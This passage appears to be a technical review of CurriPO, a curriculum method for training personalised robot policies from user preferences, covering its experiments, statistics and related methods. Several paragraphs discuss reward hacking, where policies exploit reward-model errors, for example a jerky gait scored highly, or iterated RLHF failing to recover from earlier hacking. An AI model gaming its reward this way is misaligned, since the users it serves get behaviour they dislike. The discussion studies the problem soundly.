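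|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | – | – | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| $\pi_1$ | Eve | $\pi_0$ | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| $\pi_2$ | Gita | $\pi_1$ | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| $\pi_3$ | Hugo | $\pi_2$ | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| $\pi_4$ | Finn | $\pi_2$ | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| $\pi_5$ | Gita | $\pi_3$ | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

At first only Eve is above the threshold, so CurriPO trains a policy for her. The robot learns to run slowly, and coverage becomes 0.93 for Eve, 0.72 for Finn, 0.61 for Gita and 0.30 for Hugo. Hugo is still below the threshold, so CurriPO trains next for Gita, who has the lowest coverage of the other three, starting from Eve's policy.

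In Gita's stage, the robot does not reach 3 metres per second, and she reaches only 0.78. But the robot now runs fast enough to raise Hugo from 0.30 to 0.64, which is enough to admit him. His coverage is the lowest, so CurriPO trains a policy for him next, starting from $\pi_2$, and he reaches 0.91.

Finn is now the least covered, at 0.80. The newest policy, $\pi_3$, is too fast for him and has a competence of only 0.45, so CurriPO starts his training from $\pi_2$ instead. Two policies now descend from $\pi_2$, which turns the sequence into a tree. If every stage had to continue from the newest policy, Finn's training would first have had to undo much of what the robot had learned for Hugo.

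Only Gita remains, with a competence of 0.83 under Hugo's policy, $\pi_3$. Her first stage began from a policy with a competence of 0.61 for her, so under the reuse rule she can be trained again, this time starting from $\pi_3$. She reaches 0.94 and the process stops. Eve gets $\pi_1$, Finn $\pi_4$, Gita $\pi_5$ and Hugo $\pi_3$. Nobody gets $\pi_2$, although Hugo's and Finn's training both started from it.

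Without a threshold, CurriPO would always train for the least-covered eligible user. The first stage would go to Hugo, and training would barely change the policy. Suppose it raises his coverage only from 0.22 to 0.23. He is still the least covered, and the small gain qualifies him for another attempt. He could take three stages, followed by three for Gita and three for Finn, before CurriPO reached Eve, the only user for whom training would have worked immediately. In a larger population, eight users like Hugo could use up all 24 stages.

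### Users whom training never reaches

If Gita were not in the population, Finn would be the least-covered admitted user after Eve's stage, so CurriPO would train a policy for him. That policy might have a competence of 0.95 for Finn but only 0.45 for Hugo. Hugo would remain below the threshold, and no other user would want a speed between Finn's and Hugo's.

The selection formula then picks Eve again, because her coverage of 0.93 is the lower of the two admitted users'. Later stages train on Eve's and Finn's reward models until both reach their reuse limit, and these stages help Hugo only if the robot happens to speed up. Kim and Choi give no rule for what to do when no eligible user remains. The coverage condition for stopping cannot be met either, since it applies to all users, including those below the threshold. Hugo ends up with Finn's policy, and CurriPO never trains against Hugo's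 reward model.

The same thing could happen at the start. If the initial policy does not bring any user up to the threshold, the formula selects nobody.

CurriPO therefore needs users whose preferences are close enough together that learning a policy for one user makes it feasible to learn one for the next. A hundred users who all wanted either 1 or 4 metres per second would help Hugo no more than Eve and Finn do. Kim and Choi's claim that a curriculum emerges from a diverse population depends on this spacing. They drew their scripted users at random from a continuous range of speeds or a connected range of feasible combinations, which makes large gaps unlikely when there are many users, but real preferences may be less evenly spread.

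There is some theoretical support for training on intermediate tasks. *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) studies a series of tasks in which the rewards change but the environment's behaviour does not. The learner uses a nearly optimal policy for one task to reach the states from which it begins learning the next. For one type of policy-gradient algorithm, this reduces the bound on the number of samples from exponential to polynomial in the number of states. The result assumes that someone has already chosen an appropriate sequence of tasks, whereas CurriPO has to find one among its users. CurriPO also copies the earlier policy's parameters instead of using that policy to reach new starting states, so the proof does not directly apply to it.

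CurriPO may not pick suitable stepping stones early, even when they exist. It picks users based on how well each one is covered now, without predicting whose policy would help others. In the example, training for Gita happened to admit Hugo.

A developer could fill a gap by inventing a user, for example by using an artificial reward for running at 3 metres per second in Gita's place. Averaging Finn's and Hugo's reward models might not work, because if each has a narrow peak around the preferred speed, the average has two peaks with a dip between them. Inventing users also loses some of the convenience that Kim and Choi claim for CurriPO, since someone has to design the missing tasks. The developer could instead train a policy to imitate the recorded clips that Hugo's reward model scores highest, and add it to the saved policies as a starting point.

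### High percentiles and low satisfaction

Competence measures a policy against the clips in the pool, so its meaning depends on those clips. Suppose Hugo's true satisfaction at speed $v$ is $e^{-(v-4)^2}$, a bell-shaped curve like those of Kim and Choi's scripted users. If 95% of the recorded clips are slower than 2 metres per second and none is faster than 2.5, a policy that runs steadily at 2 has a competence of about 0.95 for him. That meets the stopping rule, but his satisfaction is only 0.02. His reward model is still correct, because he does prefer 2 metres per second to anything slower.

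The reverse can happen to Eve. If half the clips are within 0.05 of her preferred speed, a policy that runs steadily at 1.1 metres per second has a competence of at most 0.5, and CurriPO does not admit her. With the same kind of curve, her satisfaction would be 0.99, so she would lose little by being left out, but her low coverage would keep the process from stopping.

Using percentiles also limits how much improvement CurriPO can measure. Once all of a policy's clips score above everything in the pool, its competence is 1, and a better policy would also get 1. A pool with few good examples for a particular user is therefore a problem even if the reward model is accurate and training succeeds.

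This may have affected Kim and Choi's experiments, though they do not report final coverage. They write that runs rarely used up the budget, so most must have ended either because every user's coverage had reached 0.9 or because no eligible user remained. Average true satisfaction was between 0.25 and 0.52, depending on the setting. If most runs ended through the coverage rule, satisfaction was often modest even when coverage had reached 0.9.

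### Errors in the reward models

CurriPO uses the same reward model to decide when to train for a user, to train the policy, and to choose which policy the user receives. An error in the reward model can therefore affect all three steps with no independent check.

Suppose Hugo's reward model gives a very high score to a jerky gait that he would dislike and that appears nowhere in the pool. Any policy that learns this gait gets a competence near 1 for him, even if CurriPO trained it for someone else. CurriPO then treats him as already well covered, gives priority to other users, and eventually assigns him the jerky policy. Percentiles limit the damage somewhat when CurriPO makes its choices, because a score a thousand times higher than anything in the pool still counts as 1. Policy training has no such limit because it uses the standardised scores directly.

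Learned reward models do make errors of this kind. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models alongside policies, then froze the reward models and used them to train new policies from scratch. In one environment, a small grid with two rooms, the original policy usually stayed in one room and produced little data about the other. The reward models sometimes scored the unfamiliar room too highly, and many of the new policies did badly. Averaging five reward models removed these failures, but Kim and Choi use only one for each user.

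In another experiment, McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that Kim and Choi also used. Training the original policy for longer, without collecting more comparisons, improved that policy but made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that good running had come to dominate the data, so the reward models had learned too little about the clumsy movement a new policy starts with. Kim and Choi's pool should have less of this problem, because it contains clips from many points in training as well as random movement. It could still have few clips of behaviour that only appears after several CurriPO stages.

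Choosing the best of many saved policies makes this problem worse, because each competence is estimated from a few episodes under an imperfect reward model, and the highest score is more likely than the others to be too high. A developer could reduce this bias by fitting a second reward model to comparisons not used to train the first, and using it only for assignment. With real users, it might be simpler to show Hugo clips from his two or three highest-scoring policies and let him choose.

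### Drift over several stages

Moving the KL reference at every stage means that no single penalty limits how far a policy ends up from $\pi_0$. It also means that a policy may keep traces of the users who came before. This is easiest to see for a chatbot that writes one reply at a time. If a stage for user $a$ and then one for user $b$ both reached their exact optimum, each would multiply a reply's probability by its own user's factor:

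$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{(f_a(x,y)+f_b(x,y))/\beta}.$$

The resulting policy would be the best one for the sum of both users' rewards, even though the second stage targeted only $b$. Each further stage in a branch would add another reward to the sum. Training directly from $\pi_0$ would suit $b$ better if it could reach its optimum, so a curriculum makes sense only when direct training gets stuck before reaching it.

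The formula also implies that the order of the stages would not matter if each stage reached its optimum, because the sum is the same in any order. But Kim and Choi found that shuffling the order greatly reduced satisfaction for hard-to-optimise users, so the benefit of the order must come from what a policy can learn in a limited number of steps. Stages that stop early may also carry over less behaviour from earlier users than the formula predicts, or different behaviour.

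Experiments with language models give another reason for caution about repeated warm starts. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a model with 410 million parameters in four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. In each round, they collected new comparisons, fitted a new reward model and trained the policy again. Starting every round from the original model was most reliable. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy moved further from the original model and its replies became less varied. It also failed to recover from earlier reward hacking, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

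CurriPO can avoid some of this because it keeps every older policy and can branch from before a bad stage. But this works only if the user's reward model scores the bad policy lower, and a policy that exploits a reward model's mistakes scores high. CurriPO also lacks the new comparisons that made Wolf and colleagues' reward models more accurate from round to round. Asking users to compare clips from newly saved policies would be a natural addition, though this would require more feedback from them.

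Wolf and colleagues start with a language model that can already follow instructions, and a policy that drifts away from it could become worse at following them. Kim and Choi's robots, however, start from a random policy, which has no useful skills to preserve.

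## What the CurriPO experiments show

Kim and Choi tested CurriPO on scripted users whose reward models were already accurate, so that differences in satisfaction would come mainly from policy training. CurriPO satisfied these users better on average than five other methods did, in every setting and with less computation. The experiments give good evidence that the order of training matters, but they don't show whether a simpler curriculum or a stronger training algorithm would do as well.

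### Robots, users and feedback

The experiments use two simulated robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In the simpler settings, users care only about speed. In the others, HalfCheetah's users also care about energy use, and Hopper's users also care about height. Kim and Choi drew each population of 12 or 100 users at random from a range of speeds or, where users have two preferences, from the combinations they considered feasible.

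A script scores each moment of behaviour by its distance from the user's target:

$$g_u(d_t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert (d_t-c_u)\oslash\eta_u\rVert^2}{b_u}\right).$$

Here $d_t$ is the robot's speed at step $t$, together with its energy use or height where those count, and $c_u$ is the user's target. The symbol $\oslash$ divides each deviation by the user's tolerance for it, $\eta_u$. The parameter $b_u$ sets how quickly satisfaction falls. A user's satisfaction with a policy is the average of $g_u$ over ten new episodes.

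Suppose a user wants a speed of 3, with a tolerance of 0.5 and $b_u=1$. A robot running steadily at 3.25 scores 0.78, one at 3.5 scores 0.37, and one at 4 scores 0.02. A robot that alternates between 2.5 and 3.5 also scores 0.37, although its average speed is exactly 3.

With clean feedback, the scripted user always picks the clip with the higher total satisfaction. The noisy feedback follows *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which simulated imperfect teachers because comparing algorithms with real people would be too slow. A noisy user gives more weight to the end of a clip, skips pairs where both clips are bad, and calls close pairs a tie. For the remaining pairs, the user chooses partly at random, favouring the better clip, and then reverses 10% of these choices by mistake.

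Kim and Choi trained every reward model until it agreed with at least 90% of held-out clean labels, so the noise was a weaker test than it sounds. Noise could still change the gaps between scores, and therefore how hard the policy was to train, but it could not leave a user with a badly inaccurate reward model. A developer working with real people would have no clean labels for this check.

### The five baselines

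Kim and Choi compared CurriPO with these methods:

- RM is the conventional approach, which goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). It trains a separate policy against each user's reward model, always from the same random starting policy.
- RM+RND adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), a network learns to predict a fixed function of what the agent observes. Its errors are larger on unfamiliar observations, so the error can serve as the bonus.
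- VPL infers each user's latent vector from eight comparisons, then trains a policy for that user.
- CPL, which Hejna, Rafailov and Sikchi (2023) introduced with colleagues, trains a policy directly on the user's comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.
- IPL, from *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), learns the long-term value of each action in such a way that the rewards these values imply agree with the user's choices.

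The first three methods use PPO, as CurriPO does, and run 1.2 million simulated steps for each user. CPL and IPL learn only from recorded data.

VPL may be a weak baseline here. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, point out that its developers considered only one-step choices. In their tests on control tasks with many steps and large state spaces, VPL suffered posterior collapse, in which the latent vector stops carrying information about the user. In Kim and Choi's experiments, VPL scored below RM in 14 of 16 settings despite having the same policy-training budget.

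### Average satisfaction

The table gives mean satisfaction over three runs. The baseline in each cell is whichever of the five did best in that setting.

| Robot and preferences | Feedback | Best baseline, 12 users | CurriPO, 12 users | Best baseline, 100 users | CurriPO, 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed | Clean | 0.388 | 0.514 | 0.352 | 0.512 |
| HalfCheetah, speed | Noisy | 0.320 | 0.386 | 0.318 | 0.522 |
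| HalfCheetah, speed and energy | Clean | 0.239 | 0.318 | 0.227 | 0.319 |
| HalfCheetah, speed and energy | Noisy | 0.220 | 0.344 | 0.191 | 0.253 |
| Hopper, speed | Clean | 0.266 | 0.355 | 0.318 | 0.415 |
| Hopper, speed | Noisy | 0.312 | 0.371 | 0.275 | 0.350 |
| Hopper, speed and height | Clean | 0.175 | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.280 |
| Hopper, speed and height | Noisy | 0.163 | 0.340 | 0.179 | 0.269 |

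CurriPO scored 1.2 to 2.1 times as high as the best baseline. The largest ratios were for Hopper with two preferences, where the baselines did worst. RM or RM+RND was the best baseline in 13 of the 16 settings, so the strongest alternative to CurriPO was usually ordinary training on the same reward models.

CurriPO's gains came mostly from users who wanted fast movement. The baselines worked well for users who preferred speeds near the low end of the range but poorly for those who wanted higher speeds, while CurriPO kept satisfaction high over much more of the range. CurriPO also raised the satisfaction of the worst-served user in all but one setting.

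Noise had no consistent effect on CurriPO. It cut satisfaction from 0.514 to 0.386 for the 12 HalfCheetah users who cared only about speed, but satisfaction was slightly higher with noise in four of the eight comparisons. A larger population didn't consistently help either. Averaged over the eight combinations of robot, preferences and feedback, CurriPO scored 0.370 with 12 users and 0.365 with 100. Kim and Choi argue that a diverse population supplies its own curriculum. The 12 users' preferences may already have been close enough together to provide the intermediate steps, in which case the other 88 users added few useful ones. A better test of their argument would vary the spacing between users' preferences and look for the point at which CurriPO stops working for users who want speed.

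The absolute scores are low, but part of the shortfall may be unavoidable. A running robot has to accelerate from rest, and its speed varies within each stride, so even an excellent policy would lose some satisfaction at many steps. Comparing each user's score with the best score of any known policy for that user would separate this loss from training failures.

### Training time

For 100 users, CurriPO took 1.6 hours to train and the baselines took 22 to 48 hours. Training each user separately for 1.2 million steps requires 120 million steps. CurriPO trains for 400,000 steps per stage and stops at 9.6 million steps, however many users there are. With 12 users, separate training needs only 14.4 million steps, and the times were closer. CurriPO took 1.1 hours and the baselines took 2.6 to 5.7 hours.

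The extra steps needed to test saved policies hardly affect this comparison. CurriPO runs each new policy for six episodes of 1,000 steps, which adds 1.5% to the steps in a stage.

These figures measure computation, not waiting time. Separate training runs are independent, so a developer with 100 machines could run them all at once. Dividing 22 to 48 hours by 100 gives 13 to 29 minutes per user. Each choice in CurriPO depends on the policies saved so far, so its stages must run one after another, and it could finish later than separate training on a large cluster. CurriPO also needs a reward model for every user, as RM does, so it does not reduce the amount of feedback a developer must collect.

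### More training, more exploration or a better algorithm

Kim and Choi tested whether the baselines only needed more training. For the HalfCheetah users whom RM and RM+RND served worst, they raised RM's training budget in increments from 400,000 to 3.2 million per user, equivalent to eight CurriPO stages. Satisfaction stayed at 0.001 for the user who wanted a speed of 5, and it rose and fell without improving steadily for the user who wanted 3.75. CurriPO reached 0.445 and 0.559 for those targets, respectively.

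An exploration bonus did not close the gap either. RM+RND did somewhat better than RM on these hard targets, but across all 16 settings it beat RM in eight and lost in eight, and both averaged 0.246. The bonus suits games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where reaching a new room is usually progress. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes agents that found more than half of the game's rooms while pursuing the bonus alone. A robot, however, can reach many unfamiliar states by falling over in new ways, without getting any closer to running fast. Kim and Choi used one fixed weight for the bonus, so a different weight might have helped more.

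These failures show that the starting policy was a poor starting point for training for fast users, but not why. One possible cause is the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied. If every clip the policy produces is far too slow, the reward model may score them all about the same. Another possible cause is a local optimum, such as a stable crawl that any small change makes worse. Starting from a policy that already runs would help in both cases, so CurriPO's success does not show which one caused the failures.

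Some of Kim and Choi's hard-to-optimise users may be hard only for PPO, a possibility these tests do not address. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) compared PPO with three other algorithms on 48 control tasks, running each algorithm 100 times per task. After 10 million steps, PPO's median run reached 30% of the maximum score on average. TD-MPC, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, reached 49% after 500,000 steps. Kim and Choi could check whether the choice of algorithm matters by training TD-MPC directly on the reward models for which RM failed.

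### Order, threshold and KL penalty

CurriPO gives each user's training a better start and also chooses the order of the stages. To separate these two effects, Kim and Choi took the sequence of users that CurriPO had followed to reach each difficult target user and shuffled the intermediate users. Each stage still started from the previous stage's policy and had the same number of steps. The table gives satisfaction for HalfCheetah users with clean feedback.

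| Target speed | 2 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurriPO's order | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.433 | 0.441 | 0.445 |
| Shuffled order | 0.428 | 0.212 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 0.128 |

CurriPO's order gave 1.4 times the satisfaction of the shuffled order at a speed of 2 and 3.5 times at a speed of 5, which is the most direct evidence that the curriculum itself matters. At a speed of 5, even the shuffled order did far better than conventional training, which scored 0.001, so starting from other users' policies helps in almost any order. Going by these figures, starting from those policies accounts for a little over a quarter of CurriPO's gain at that speed, and the order accounts for the rest.

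Removing the admission threshold was just as damaging, lowering CurriPO's average over the eight settings with 100 users from 0.365 to 0.208. RM averaged 0.244 in those settings, so CurriPO without its threshold did worse than conventional training, although it used far fewer steps.

Kim and Choi conclude that the threshold does not need careful tuning, because average satisfaction stayed between 0.356 and 0.365 for thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70. Results in individual settings varied much more. For HalfCheetah users with clean feedback and preferences over speed and energy, satisfaction was 0.327 at a threshold of 0.55 but 0.174 at 0.50, which is worse than RM's 0.227. For Hopper users with clean feedback who cared only about speed, satisfaction was 0.525 at a threshold of 0.55, well above the 0.415 at the default of 0.60. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, but a developer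 cannot rely on an average over eight populations when serving only one.

Removing the KL penalty lowered mean satisfaction in 14 of the 16 settings. The biggest drop, from 0.514 to 0.244, was in the HalfCheetah setting with 12 users who cared only about speed and gave clean feedback. The spread between runs in that setting grew from 0.016 to 0.139, which suggests that some runs performed badly while others did not. In the other two settings, both Hopper with 12 users, mean satisfaction rose from 0.355 to 0.362 with clean feedback on speed, and from 0.340 to 0.360 with noisy feedback on speed and height. Both increases are well within the variation between runs.

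The spread was larger without the penalty in 13 of the 16 settings. Kim and Choi attribute this to the policy moving too far from its starting point during some stages. Because their test removed the penalty altogether, it supports having some penalty but does not show that the reference policy has to change at each stage, as it does in CurriPO.

Kim and Choi also gave the baselines CurriPO's rule for assigning saved policies to users, which improved them only slightly. They found that CurriPO did much worse when it had to follow a single path without branching or reuse.

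### What three runs can establish

Kim and Choi compared CurriPO with each baseline across eight settings using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences consistently go in one direction. The p-value was $0.0078$ for every baseline.

The p-value of 0.0078 is the smallest that the two-sided test can produce with eight pairs. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so all eight would favour CurriPO with a probability of $1/2^8$, or 1 in 256. Counting the opposite outcome doubles this to 2 in 256. The p-value would be the same whether CurriPO led by 0.001 or by 0.5. Correcting for five baselines multiplies it by five, to 0.039, still below the usual limit of 0.05.

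The calculation treats the settings as independent, but they share two robots, one training algorithm and one way of scripting users. If CurriPO happens to suit HalfCheetah, it will probably do well in every HalfCheetah setting. The test is good evidence that CurriPO beats these baselines on these robots, but much weaker evidence that it would do so on others.

Three runs per setting are also few for reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) warns that averages from a handful of runs can lead to conclusions that a fuller analysis does not support. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, for example, the methods' confidence bands overlapped for most of training when each had three runs, so their ranking was unclear. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree closely, but 17 more runs gave different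 results and widened the interval.

The reported spreads can also hide occasional failures. Tanaka and Mahmood found that about 30% of PPO runs failed on one task, but the failed runs fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. If CurriPO failed that often, a set of three runs would include no failures about a third of the time.

Averaging over users makes the baselines less sensitive to failed training runs. One repetition of RM with 100 users contains 100 separate runs, so a few failures hardly change the mean. CurriPO's stages build on one another, so a bad early stage can leave later users without a good starting policy. Its results could therefore vary more between repetitions, and it is the method that most needs extra runs. Twenty CurriPO repetitions with 100 users, at 1.6 hours each, would take 32 hours, about as long as one repetition of some baselines.

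CurriPO's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since it came first in all 16 settings by at least 0.059. The exact ratios and the small differences between versions of CurriPO are much less certain.

### Missing comparisons

None of the five baselines is a curriculum, so the results do not show that CurriPO's way of choosing users is better than a simpler one. In the settings where users care only about speed, a developer could estimate each user's preferred speed from the clips they chose, then train from slow to fast. The shuffled order is a much weaker comparison than this slow-to-fast curriculum would be. CurriPO should have a clearer advantage when preferences have several dimensions and no obvious order, but that also needs to be tested against another curriculum.

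Kim and Choi also did not test PPO starting from a policy that imitates each user's highest-scoring recorded clips. CPL starts by imitating the whole pool of clips, but it never trains in the simulator.

Comparing CurriPO with a method that groups similar users would be a more demanding test of its advantage in training steps. Kim and colleagues, from the same research group, had already tested such a method, PREC, on robots including HalfCheetah and Hopper. Training a policy for each of PREC's five groups, at 1.2 million steps per policy, would take 6 million steps, less than CurriPO's limit. PREC might not serve the fast users any better than RM does, since pooling scarce feedback matters less when every reward model is already accurate. PREC also trains its policies entirely from recorded data.

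Another limitation is that each scripted user has one fixed target. Real people may like two different gaits, or change their minds after seeing what the robot can do. Some evidence suggests that scripts are a fair substitute for human labelling when the goal is shared. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, agents that learned Atari games from real people's comparisons usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. That experiment measured success by each game's own score, so it has no bearing on how personal tastes are distributed, which CurriPO depends on.

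Kim and Choi leave language models and feedback from real users to future work. Chatbot users' tastes may have wider gaps between them than the preferred speeds in the experiments, which form a continuous range.

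## Reusing reward models and sharing policies among users

CurriPO starts one user's training from a policy it trained for someone else. It can also train on a user's reward model again once a better starting policy exists, and it can give one finished policy to several users. The alternatives to CurriPO share other things, such as feedback or parameters.

### What each kind of reuse adds to CurriPO

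Kim and Choi tested two reduced versions of CurriPO, both of which train on each reward model only once. In Chain, every stage starts from the newest policy. In the other version, a stage can start from any saved policy. The table shows satisfaction averaged over the eight combinations of robot, preferences and feedback. RM is ordinary training, with a separate policy for each user.

| Method | 12 users | 100 users |
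|---|---|---|
| RM | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| RM, with users sharing the trained policies | 0.267 | 0.258 |
| Chain | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Branching without reuse of reward models | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Full CurriPO | 0.370 | 0.365 |

Branching accounts for at least nine tenths of the difference between Chain and the full method. Chain also starts users' training from other users' policies, yet it did no better than RM with shared policies. In the shuffled-order test, almost any trained policy was a better start than a random one for the users who want the fastest running. Across a population, a warm start seems to help only when the method can choose which policy to start from. Chain had a smaller training budget than RM, so the comparison slightly favors RM.

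Nearly four fifths of Chain's drop between 12 and 100 users came from populations of Hopper users who care only about speed. With clean feedback their average fell from 0.324 to 0.081, and all three runs did about equally badly. Kim and Choi do not explain this, but an early stage may have left the robot with a gait that later training could not repair. Chain has to build on such a policy, while CurriPO can go back to an older one.

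Training again on an earlier reward model raised average satisfaction by only about 0.01 for 12 users and 0.006 for 100. In five of the 16 settings, the results with and without this option match to three decimal places, including the spread between runs, so CurriPO probably never used it there. It raised mean satisfaction in ten of the other 11 settings, by at most 0.034, and reduced the spread between runs in nine of those 11. For 12 Hopper users with clean feedback on speed, the spread fell from 0.190 to 0.059 while the mean barely changed. Training again may therefore help most in runs where a user's first stage went badly, though three runs per setting are too few to confirm this.

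The case studies show larger effects. Kim and Choi tracked individual users' true satisfaction as the set of saved policies grew. In some cases, starting from an early policy and training it on a user's reward model made that user less satisfied. Later, starting from a policy learned for another user and training it on the same reward model raised satisfaction substantially. Since the reward model had not changed, the starting policy must have made the difference.

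Kim and Choi presented these users as examples of rescue, so they are not a random sample. A few users can gain a lot while the average barely changes. If one user in 100 goes from 0 to 0.5, the mean rises by 0.005, which is close to the whole benefit of reuse in the larger populations. The minimum and the geometric mean would show such a rescue better, but Kim and Choi report those only for the full method and the baselines.

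In the test of shared assignment, each user received whichever of a baseline's trained policies their reward model scored highest. This helped in 79 of 80 comparisons, but only slightly. For RM, it closed 16% of the gap to CurriPO with 12 users and 11% with 100. Sharing lets a user whose own training failed use another user's policy, but it can't help a user like Hugo if no policy learned to run fast.

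### Grouping users by their feedback

PREC, Kim and colleagues' method for hard-to-learn users, groups the users who will share a policy before training any policies. It first trains a network on everyone's recorded movement to predict how the robot's state changes from one step to the next. This training needs no labels, so labelling mistakes cannot affect it. PREC next freezes the network and adds a small reward model for each of $K$ groups, then alternates between two steps.

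In the assignment step, each user joins the group whose reward model best explains his or her labels:

$$z_u=\arg\max_k\;\rho_k\prod_{m}P_k(y_{um}\mid \xi_{um}).$$

Here $y_{um}$ is user $u$'s good-or-bad label for clip $\xi_{um}$, $P_k$ is the probability that group $k$'s reward model gives to that label, and $\rho_k$ is a fixed prior weight for the group. Small differences in probability compound quickly over many labels. If one group's model gives each of Eve's 50 labels a probability of 0.7 and another's gives each 0.6, her full set of labels is more than 2,000 times as likely under the first model.

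In the update step, PREC refits every group's reward model to everyone's labels, with weights

$$\omega_{uk}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z_u=k,\\ \nu & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Kim and colleagues call this update leaky because a little of every user's feedback reaches the other groups. They set the leak $\nu$ to 0.05 and repeat the two steps eight times. They prove that, as long as the prior weights stay fixed, neither step can lower a shared objective, which is a lower bound on the likelihood of all the labels. The proof does not guarantee that PREC finds the best grouping.

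Labels from outside a group matter most when the group is small. With 30 users who each gave the same number of labels, outsiders' labels make up 9% of the total weight for a group of ten and 41% for a group of two. This stops the smaller group's reward model from fitting the noise in two people's labels, but it could also pull the model away from an unusual taste and towards the common one.

In the experiments, the benefit outweighed this drawback. Adding the leak to the full method raised the average utility of the worst-off 30% of users on all four robots, and on the two-legged Walker2d it rose from 0.364 to 0.481. But this result depended on the pretrained network. When an ordinary network replaced it, the leak lowered all three welfare measures on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

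Kim and colleagues also checked whether the groups matched the scripted users' true preferences. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when users are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. With 50 labels per user and five groups, PREC averaged 0.54 and the best alternative averaged 0.27, even though the alternative was given the features that determine the users' preferences while PREC learned from raw movement. With two groups, the scores were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.62.

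With clean labels, three or five policies outperformed both a single policy and fully individual ones on every robot, in mean, Nash and worst-off utility. This advantage largely held when noise changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

These results are less informative about users who are hard to optimise for, because two fifths of PREC's recorded data came from expert policies and so already contained good movement to copy. A developer could combine the two methods by running CurriPO on PREC's group reward models. This would give CurriPO steadier reward models but fewer of them, and five groups may be too different for training on one to help with training on another.

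### Grouping users by the policies that suit them

Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, also alternate between grouping and training, but they group users by results. They take each user's reward function as given and look for the $k$ policies that give $n$ users the highest total reward. Checking every possible assignment is out of the question, because there are $k^n$ of them. Two easier problems replace it:

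1. With the policies fixed, assign each user to the policy that earns the most under his or her reward function.
2. With the assignments fixed, train each policy on the sum of its users' rewards.

If the training step improves each policy, total reward never falls, and the process settles at a local maximum. Ivanov and Ben-Porat modelled the method on K-means clustering, and as with K-means, a different starting point can lead to a different grouping.

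The two ways of grouping users can produce different groups. Suppose one user wants a policy that runs at 4 metres per second and another wants one that runs at 5, but no policy can exceed 3. Their labels differ, so PREC might separate them if it has enough groups. A method that compares results would put them together without making either user worse off, because the policy that runs at 3 is the best available for both.

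Adding up users' rewards creates problems that PREC avoids. A user whose reward function has a wider range counts for more in the sum, and a policy shared by nine users who want slow running and one who wants fast running will mostly learn to run slowly. Ivanov and Ben-Porat acknowledge that maximising the total may distribute rewards unevenly. Their method also lacks a curriculum, so if no policy can yet earn a particular user any reward, assigning that user to the best policy changes little.

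### Portfolios for a developer who has not chosen a welfare measure

Sometimes one policy has to serve everybody, as when a health programme decides which members to call each week. How to weigh people's interests is then an open question. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) prepares a small set of policies for a decision-maker to choose from. Each is the best policy under one of the generalised means, a family of averages with a parameter $p$ that includes the minimum ($p=-\infty$), the geometric mean ($p=0$) and the ordinary mean ($p=1$).

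A set of policies is an $\alpha$-approximate portfolio if, for every $p$ in this range, at least one policy in it achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible value. Kim, Moondra and colleagues prove that a portfolio needs a number of policies proportional to at most

$$\frac{\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest, both of which must be positive.

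A generalised mean of fixed utilities never falls as $p$ rises. The best policy for some $p$ therefore has at least the same value at any larger $q$, so it remains good enough until the best possible value has grown by a factor of $1/\alpha$. Only then does the portfolio need another policy. The best possible value can grow by a factor of at most $\kappa$ over the whole range, which limits the number of policies needed. With $\kappa=10$, a developer who knew exactly where to switch would need at most 22 policies for $\alpha=0.9$ and five for $\alpha=0.6$.

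The number of users does not appear in the bound, because the portfolio covers different ways of combining their interests. Chloe still gets the same policy as everyone else, and it may suit her badly whichever policy the developer picks.

In experiments, portfolios were smaller than the bound suggests. In a simulation of disaster relief for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, one policy reached 71% of the best value for the least favourable $p$, two reached 90% and four reached 99.8%. Five policies picked at random reached 63%. The best value here is the highest among a finite set of policies trained in advance, so these figures show how well a few policies represent that set. Building the portfolio of four required solving for the best policy 43 times, while a method that did so only four times reached 92%.

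Kim, Moondra and colleagues also give a reason for warm starts between similar objectives. The best policy for $p$ falls short of the best possible value at $q$ by an amount at most proportional to $q-p$, so it is a sensible starting point for training on $q$. This bound covers only the quality of the starting policy, and training could still be slow if the reward varies little across the policy's outputs.

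### Merging separately trained policies

For language models, there is a way to make new policies without more training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for each of six preferences, then averaged the copies' parameters:

$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

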